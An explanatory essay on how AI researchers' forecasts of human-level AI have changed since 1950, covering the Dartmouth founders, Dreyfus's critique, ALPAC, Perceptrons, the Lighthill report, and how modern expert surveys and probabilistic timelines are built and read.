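# How AI researchers' expectations of progress have risen and fallen since 1950, and why experts disagree today

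## What expert optimism about AI means and how it is recorded

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a named field of research in 1956, at a summer conference at Dartmouth College, and its researchers have disagreed ever since about when machines will match human beings. Several of the founders expected to live to see it. One of them, Marvin Minsky, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the human intellect would remain beyond machines. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser read histories of the field alongside the original texts and concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines even as a medium-term possibility.

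Experts' forecasts for advanced AI lie decades apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues noted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, that some leaders of "frontier" laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, expect human-level AI within one to four years. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, published its fourth survey of AI researchers in September 2026, and the pooled answer was 2042, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The middle answer of the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) was 2050. These dates do not all refer to the same event, so they cannot be compared directly.

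### Speed and consequences

In this history, "optimism" means expecting fast progress. In everyday speech it means expecting AI to turn out well, which is a separate question. Many of the people who predict the earliest dates for advanced AI are also among the most frightened of it.

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the people who entered a forecasting survey about AI in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters also gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be "extremely bad", on the scale of human extinction. Epoch describes the group, roughly, as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety, so this combination of high expectations and fear may be rarer in the field at large. It is not confined to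 juniors, though. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounted that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a senior researcher on AI safety, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Anyone with that fear must also expect very capable machines soon.

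An expert who dismisses the extinction scenario can still worry about other dangers from AI. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people overstate the risk of an AI takeover. In a remark in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he called the capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger, arguing that people will get all their information through AI.

Researchers can also be hopeful and fearful about AI at the same time. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts and found that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Of the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Knowing that someone is optimistic about outcomes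 tells us very little about when they expect human-level AI, so separate labels for timing are useful. A *confident forecaster* thinks human-level AI more likely than not within about five years. A *guarded forecaster* expects it to take a decade or much longer, or to need methods that nobody has found yet.

### What the dates are dates of

In AI research, a *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. The level matters a great deal, but people often leave it vague.

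*High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, has the most exact definition in wide use. Grace and colleagues told their respondents that it arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. "Every task" appears to include even plumbing and surgery. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project's invitation to a public forecasting survey, uses the same label for something easier, covering only cognitive tasks. The median answer in the previous year's round was 2030.

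*Full automation of labour*, a term from the same AI Impacts surveys, is the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation's work better and more cheaply than human workers. The question is again about feasibility. The same researchers give dates more than half a century apart for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job, though the first might be expected to imply the second. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain this effect of wording.

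*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, roughly means an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but it has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues require a system to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, requires enough intelligence to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a definition based on a well-trained human, and 22% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. A sample of 103 is too small to show how common that opinion is. But some researchers say AGI already exists and others expect it to be decades away, so they can hardly all mean the same thing by it.

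Experts who expect the same events can give different dates for AGI because they define the term differently. Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Omar, and their economist friend all expect software in 2031 that can do any job done at a keyboard as well as a competent professional can. They also expect robots in 2045 that can rewire an old house more cheaply than an electrician, and they think most firms will have reorganised around such machines by 2055. When a journalist asks them for the year of AGI, Ruth says 2031 because she has office work in mind. Omar says 2045 because he thinks "general" should include manual work. The economist says 2055 because she thinks a technology has arrived when it changes how people work. The journalist may report that the experts disagree by 24 years, even though their forecasts are the same.

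Sarma and colleagues distinguish AI's technical capability, its deployment in real operations and the transformation of society. They attribute much apparent disagreement to differences in which of these forecasters are predicting. Alexander forecasts capability and deployment separately. He gives an even chance of AGI by 2034, and an even chance that the *diffusion gap* is shorter than ten years. The gap is the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them.

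This does not resolve the whole dispute. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often still reach very different conclusions, as Sarma and colleagues also found.

### How to read a forecast with probabilities in it

Careful forecasters usually spread their probability over many years instead of naming one. They report the years by which they give an event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the 50% year is called the *median*. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, which leaves a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045 or never.

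Grace and colleagues collected three such points from every respondent. Half the respondents received the probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and supplied the years. The other half received the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the cumulative form of the gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards one. Call the curve of person *i* Fᵢ(t), the probability that the event has happened by year t. With n people, the group's forecast is the plain average:

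F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The group's 50% year is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. In the 2023 survey, the 50% year for HLMI was 2047 and the 10% year was 2027. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. For example, a gamma curve always rises towards one, so it cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks the event may never happen.

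Averaging the curves can also give a different year from taking the middle person's answer. Suppose three people have 50% years of 2030, 2035 and 2100. The middle answer is 2035, but in that year their curves might stand at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. These average 0.43, so the pooled curve has not yet reached one half. This matters when comparing the AI Futures Project, which reports the middle of its forecasters' medians, with AI Impacts, which reports the pooled curve.

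The assumptions behind a forecast also affect what it means. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, generalists chosen for an accurate record on past questions, gave a median year of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their median probability that it would arrive before 2100 was 80%. A single person with both beliefs would put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

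When a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening by some year and the year passes without it, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, which treated this outcome as being as likely as not. Suppose a second forecaster had given the event a 10% chance by the same year. The first assigned a probability of 0.5 to the event not happening and the second assigned 0.9, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of 1.8. If the first had said 95%, the factor would be 18, which is much stronger evidence. A forecaster with many 50% dates on record should see about half of them pass without the event.

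Newspapers tend to miss this distinction. The AI Futures Project became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. When the group's members later changed their forecast dates, several articles implied that they had once been sure of 2027. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that it was "highly uncertain" and could not confidently name a year. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, reports that one forecast linked to the project gave roughly a 25% chance that AI would code better than the best human programmers in 2027.

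### Three kinds of record

Nearly all the evidence from the early decades comes from published statements, such as talks, articles, interviews and occasional wagers. These leave a written record, but people repeat the striking ones and forget the rest. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives several further reasons to distrust the article, whose author got Alan Turing's first name wrong. By contrast, few people quote the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 that the period in which people and computers would think best as partners might last 10 years or 500. Collections of old predictions are selective too. Muehlhauser examined one and found that about 70% of its entries came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from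 the 1990s, and people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012.

Published statements are also often hard to test. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend extracting a falsifiable claim from each one. They give the example of an author who predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which readers can't test until they work out what would count as one. Companies' predictions can be unclear too. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, could not determine what probability the company gives this, because some of the company's statements sound like better than even odds and others sound weaker.

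Surveys ask everyone the same question and count cautious researchers as much as quotable ones. Their weakness is that respondents select themselves, or the organisers select them. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a well-known survey in 2012 and 2013 with 170 respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) pointed out that only 29 of them came from a list of the hundred most-cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and so presumably already took the idea seriously.

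AI Impacts avoids that fault by writing to everyone it can reach who published at leading conferences, but most do not reply. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 of 1,634 researchers, or 21%, replied in the first round. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the round published in 2026. In its *FAQ*, the group defends its sample by saying that it pays respondents, that its invitations do not mention risk, and that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median chance of catastrophe as everybody else.

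That last check is a good one, but it covers risk, not dates. The known gaps in the sample seem, if anything, to make the published year for HLMI too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often and expected HLMI sooner. Staff at the frontier labs are probably under-represented too, because their employers publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

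An open invitation can distort the results enormously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience of an event at Harvard with the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was around 50%, while the researchers' was 5%. Slightly different wording and a gap of more than two years explain some of the difference, but much of it must come from who chose to attend.

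Forecasts scored against what happened are in principle the best of the three records, because they are judged on accuracy. Their weakness is that only short-range forecasts can be scored so far. Forecasters in the AI Futures Project's survey were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, for example, but nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI by 2042. 80,000 Hours adds that skill at forecasting near-term current events may not carry over to distant and radically new ones. A smaller problem affects group forecasts of every sort. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* notes that the average can move because different people have joined, even if nobody has changed their mind.

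### Who counts as an expert

Most surveys of AI experts sample academic authors. They know the technology, but as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents, they are experts in AI research and not in forecasting it. Staff at AI laboratories know the most about the next generation of systems, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on those systems, which may affect their judgement.

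For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that it would set off an *intelligence explosion*, meaning rapidly accelerating progress once AI does the research that improves AI.

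Professional forecasters have practice with probabilities but usually less technical knowledge than AI researchers. Some of their teams attract people who already find AI especially interesting, so self-selection is a problem here too.

The record gives little support for dismissing outside critics, such as philosophers, economists and cognitive scientists, because of their credentials. Armstrong and colleagues found no visible difference between the dates that experts and non-experts had predicted for AI. They also compared the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference with the objections of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom many AI researchers of the 1960s disliked. They concluded that the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable by any reasonable standard of the time, but that Dreyfus turned out to be much closer to the truth.

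## 1950 to 1970: why the founders expected human-level machines within a generation

Alan Turing gave one of the first dated forecasts in 1950, when he proposed a test of machine intelligence. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. As Armstrong and colleagues summarise him, Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass about 30% of the time. Several of the people who founded AI a few years later expected much faster progress.

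### The forecasts and what became of them

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth conference, where ten people would work for two months. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these in one summer. They gave no date for a machine equal to a human being.

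In *AI prediction case study 1*, a post drawn from his paper with Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, Armstrong calls the proposal a plan and finds it careful in its details. For example, the organisers knew that trying every possibility is hopelessly inefficient. He thinks they should have added some doubt about which parts would be hard. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

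Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote a talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), that Simon gave at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He told the audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

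The first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. In October 1960, the chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice, according to *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). The strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an anonymous online list of failed forecasts. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

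Simon's second prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. By 1965 the nearest candidate was Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which had proved an elementary theorem about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle. One reviewer praised the program, saying that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for two thousand years, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had announced it in about AD 300. Gelernter's own forecast in 1960, that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, was wrong.

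The third prediction was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This is hard to score because it depends on which critics one asks. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. Newell and Simon did change psychology. Their book *Human Problem Solving* was highly influential, as the book chapter *Allen Newell* notes, but it came out in 1972, and one influential book does not show that most theories took this form.

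Unlike most of the founders' generation, I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, published several predictions, so we can see how his dates changed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted an intelligence explosion in 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion.

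Good thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with the baby Newton's only slightly more. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, to about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date seems to have slipped by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970, although the two forecasts were for slightly different events.

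Minsky's first statement was vaguer. In 1961, Minsky (1927–2016) wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his own lifetime. In 1967, he said he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

### Two quotations that lost their context

Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser checked the passage and found that Simon also said people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services.

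In economics, people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if a machine does it better. If a machine could do the work of fifty clerks or of two bulldozer drivers, it would outperform a person at both jobs, but a firm with only a few such machines would use them for clerical work and keep hiring drivers. Muehlhauser takes the context of Simon's famous line as a reason to doubt that Simon meant anything like human-level machines. The context does make Simon's forecast about employment much more modest than the line suggests. I would not say the same of his technical forecast, since people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them.

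The "three to eight years" quotation in *Life* magazine is less reliable. Brad Darrach's November 1970 article was about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. In it, Minsky supposedly promised a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics" and then teach itself to genius level in a few months. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he said Darrach had made the quotation up.

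Others who were there support him. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was moving the robot from one computer system to another during the visit and never demonstrated anything. The historian Daniel Crevier adds that Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

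Minsky's actual view in 1970 is less clear. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could not find McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, or Minsky endorsing it before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was. It is safest to disregard the *Life* quotation and judge him on what he published in 1961 and 1967.

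### Why they were so confident

By the early 1960s computers had done several things that people regarded as signs of high intelligence. The Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which steps to try first. The same team's General Problem Solver compared its current position with its goal, searched for an operation that would reduce the difference, and set smaller goals along the way. It could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned as it played, beat a former champion of Connecticut.

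The founders drew broad conclusions from these results. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher of that generation, and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the young researchers treated chess as the core of human intellect. The researchers reasoned roughly that chess takes a great deal of thought and that all intelligent behaviour rests on the same few principles, so whoever found those principles in chess could apply them everywhere else. They were assuming that the principles were shared, and there was evidence against this at the time. Feigenbaum and McCorduck point out that many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else.

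A more theoretical reason for confidence was the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. By 1955, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Newell and Simon had concluded that strings of bits in a computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world. If that is right, and if thought consists of operations on such strings, a computer needs only the right program to think. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes the resulting hope that enough structured facts and premises would eventually add up to broad intelligence. The General Problem Solver seemed to confirm this view because it used one procedure for different puzzles. But a programmer had to turn each puzzle into symbols first, and nobody had shown that a machine could do this.

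Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, disagreed with Newell and Simon about how to build a mind. His perceptron was an artificial neural network, a machine loosely modelled on brain cells. Its 400 light sensors fed about 1,000 artificial neurons, which produced a single output. In 1958 the *New York Times* quoted him as saying that it would be "the first device to think as the human brain". Like Newell and Simon, he drew a conclusion about thought in general from a small demonstration.

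The founders also judged how hard a task was by how hard people find it. Computers were already doing mathematics that only skilled people could do, so it seemed likely that they would soon manage things any child can do, such as understanding a sentence. But seeing and moving turned out to need far more computation than formal reasoning, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Armstrong argues in *AI prediction case study 1* that nobody had good grounds to suspect this in 1955, and that the organisers had long records of turning difficult problems into working models. He does think the small memories of early computers were a warning. The IBM 701, which Rochester designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, so expecting intelligence from computers of that period meant assuming that most of the brain's processing is wasted.

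### The first-step fallacy

In 1982 a writer for *Fortune* used the term "first-step fallacy" for the common mistake of assuming that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent one. People who tried to take the next step usually ran into the *combinatorial explosion*, the growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger.

Chess shows how quickly this happens. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so the number of sequences n moves long is

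30 × 30 × … × 30 = 30ⁿ

There are 729 million possible sequences of six moves, counting both players, and about 5 × 10¹⁷ sequences of twelve. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would finish the first search in twelve minutes and the second in about 17,000 years. A small puzzle is solved before this growth matters, so success on it is little evidence that the same method will work on bigger problems.

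Heuristics were supposed to solve this by cutting off unpromising lines of search. Dreyfus replied that every chess heuristic then known either threw away some good moves or failed to stop the explosion. He also reported that a program by the logician Hao Wang had proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes with no heuristics. This suggests the Logic Theorist's results were weaker evidence about human reasoning than its creators believed, because a machine could do the same task better in a quite different way.

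### Bar-Hillel and Shannon

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, turned against the field's main goal. In a report published in 1960, he wrote that researchers had quickly solved many problems in the first year, though only the simple ones, and that this progress had convinced people a working system was close.

Bar-Hillel's best argument concerns the sentence "The box was in the pen." Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it there. Any reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. That takes knowledge of how big things are, which neither grammar nor a dictionary supplies. Bar-Hillel considered giving the computer an encyclopedia but called the idea "utterly chimerical", arguing that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality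 translation was unattainable, even in the long run.

Bar-Hillel was right about his own period. By 1964 five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and had mainly gained a better idea of how complicated language is. But he was wrong that no "imaginable" program could choose the right meaning. By 2021, as IEEE Spectrum noted, web browsers were translating between dozens of languages. He had also written, however, that machines would never translate well unless their programs could learn, in a sophisticated sense of the word, and the later systems did learn from data.

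Shannon had doubts even though he had helped to organise the Dartmouth conference. At a panel discussion in 1961 he accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine. But somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do, and the imitation might be extremely slow. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". In such a computer, groups of components would work together, and no single component would have a simple function.

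This is a fair description of the neural networks that eventually succeeded, although they run on ordinary digital chips. In 1963 Shannon predicted that neural models would produce nothing spectacular within a decade or two, though he thought heuristic programming had better prospects. He put the day when machines might outsmart people "a long way in the future", but he also warned that technological prophecies are usually too conservative. Muehlhauser judges his expectations reasonable even in hindsight.

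### What Dreyfus said that search programs lack

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, who worked with computers at RAND. Brey (2001) relates that RAND hired Dreyfus, a philosopher, as a consultant to evaluate its AI research, which Newell and Simon led. His report compared their field to alchemy. The alchemists had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this early success kept them trying to turn lead into gold for centuries. Dreyfus also mocked the founders' idea of progress. He said that by their standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on his way to the moon.

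The substance of the report is an account of three things that people do and that the programs of the time did not.

Dreyfus called the first *fringe consciousness*. His example was a chess player's spoken commentary from one of Simon's own papers. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then starts working through moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions per move, far too few to have found the weak piece by checking everything. Dreyfus argued that the whole board influences where a player looks, without the player examining it piece by piece.

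People can also tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning program for logic problems used twelve operations, which they had sorted into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones before it ran. Dreyfus pointed out that this sorting was the part that took insight, and that the programmers had done it themselves.

His third item was *ambiguity tolerance*. "Stand near me" might mean a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, but much closer when said to a child in a crowd. People make the meaning only as precise as the situation requires. A program that had to work out the meaning of every word from its context would also have to work out the context from the words, which is circular.

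Dreyfus used these ideas to predict where AI would succeed, and wrote that "the boundary is near". He expected good results in rote association and in simple formal tasks such as checkers and elementary logic, but only a little progress in chess and difficult mathematics. He expected no progress with digital computers on ordinary language or the recognition of varied patterns.

### The field's reply and a later verdict

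Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's report, according to Brey. The longest answer came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) described a game he had arranged between Dreyfus and a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, but the program beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the state of the art in 1965 and had made no prediction.

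Papert's more serious complaint was that Dreyfus had confused difficulty with impossibility. Dreyfus, he argued, had taken nearly all his evidence from the field's first few years, when small teams wrote error-filled programs for weak computers, and had never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. Papert denied that the field was stagnating. He argued that it was maturing as aviation had, from people building whole aeroplanes to people solving technical problems, and that nobody judged the Wright brothers by the length of their first flight, which was twelve seconds.

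Papert also rejected Dreyfus's appeal to how thinking feels. Samuel's program played good checkers without imitating human thought, so a machine need not find moves the way a person does. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses would have to leave out some facts that might matter, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod, so it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that every person leaves out facts too.

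I think Papert was right, and Dreyfus wrong, about what digital computers can do in principle. One has since beaten the world chess champion, and others have learned to translate and to recognise pictures. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by noting that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. That reading fits much of Dreyfus's report but not its summary, where he says that major progress must await "computers of an entirely different sort".

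Dreyfus had the better case on the methods of the day and on how long success would take. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading Dreyfus's report he found its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct "for roughly the right reasons", and found that researchers who did respond had often misrepresented it. Armstrong and colleagues add that Dreyfus might have improved the field if he had been less hostile to the people in it. Papert's reply to Dreyfus also gave a reason to expect slow progress. He argued that general intelligence depends on a great deal of knowledge, probably more than one programmer could put into one computer, so shortages of money and talented people would slow the work.

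### Did the optimists speak for the field?

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers give no hint of how soon their authors expected human-level machines. The collection of 65 published forecasts he examined has only five by early AI scientists from before 1971. Researchers who expected a breakthrough in ten years had more reason to publish a forecast than those who expected little progress for fifty. The surviving record therefore probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was. It is impossible to tell by how much, since Shannon is the only clear doubter Muehlhauser found among the early AI scientists.

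People in related fields were often unconvinced. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, told the 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him his general picture was "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. A chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read the papers behind the ten-year chess forecast and remembered laughing at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

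The optimists could be cautious when they wrote for specialists. In 1955 Newell surveyed the mechanisms a chess program might need and called them so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. In December 1962, five years into the ten-year forecast he had made with Simon, he listed the basic problems in organising their programs and admitted that most remained unsolved. In the first known poll of researchers, in 1972, the largest group expected machines with adult human intelligence to be more than fifty years away.

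## 1966 to 2011: two losses of confidence and the boom between them

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences chose John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director whom McCarthy had failed to win over in 1961, to lead the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee was to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on the machine translation research they had been funding. ALPAC's report was the first of several public setbacks for AI.

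### Machine translation loses its backers

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as going from a foreign text to a useful English one with no human editor. It reported that nobody had done this for general scientific text and that no such system was "in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output in 1962, and the corrected versions took slightly longer and cost more than human translations. Readers of uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics read 21% more slowly and understood 29% less than readers of human translations.

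The committee printed samples from an article on space biology. One system translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses the same words for both. Another produced "maritime piglets" for guinea pigs. Bar-Hillel had predicted this kind of mistake with his example of the toy box in the pen. Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, wrote in 1964 that the work had hit "a semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it was translating.

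ALPAC also printed some sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration. They were more readable than anything the four newer systems produced, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks this comparison was a major flaw. The demonstration program only had to translate a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate unprepared text. He is right that the comparison was a poor measure of ten years' progress, but it does show how little the 1954 success had revealed about translating ordinary text.

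Hutchins corrects two other parts of the story. ALPAC's often-repeated figure of $20 million for government spending on machine translation includes computer equipment and unrelated linguistics, and he puts the true sum nearer $12 or $13 million. American work also did not all stop in 1966. The Georgetown project received no money after 1963, while Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. He still blames ALPAC for ending substantial American funding for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), a reporter for *Science*, wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose".

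The committee gave its advice partly because the government had more translators than it needed, so even a working machine would not have met an urgent need. Pierce himself wanted the National Science Foundation to spend $2.5 to $3 million a year on basic research into language with computers. He asked for large projects, because small-scale experiments had proved "seriously deceptive".

### *Perceptrons* and the Lighthill report

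In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical results about simple neural networks of the kind Rosenblatt had built. The best-known example concerns "exclusive or", a task in which the network must switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The task then sets these conditions:

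Both inputs off, neuron off: 0 ≤ θ

One input on, neuron on: w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ

Both inputs on, neuron off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The middle line implies that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy every line, so training cannot find any that do.

A network with an extra layer can do the task. One neuron detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third switches on when the first is active and the second is not. The proof therefore did not apply to larger networks, but *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports that researchers largely abandoned the approach anyway. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook Muehlhauser quotes, write that funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing".

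In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he approved of automation for specific purposes and of computer models of the nervous system. He was much harsher about what he called "building robots", meaning machines and programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. He doubted that this work held the field together, as it was supposed to. He wrote that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

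Some researchers remained confident. Lighthill reported that "able and respected scientists" wrote to him in 1972 with predictions of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than humans by 2000. He thought it wise to compare these predictions with how earlier ones had turned out.

An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill's report describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. According to one history in Muehlhauser's review, the government relied on the report in ending support for AI at all but two universities.

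### Why small successes did not grow

Lighthill named one general cause for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion that had already troubled the chess programs of the 1960s. A whole game shows how large the numbers become. Suppose that a game lasts 80 half-moves, 40 by each player, and that the player to move always has about 35 legal choices. (Estimates of the average vary, and 30 is also common.) The number of possible lines of play is

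35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³

A computer that had checked a billion lines a second since the beginning of the universe would have checked fewer than 10²⁷.

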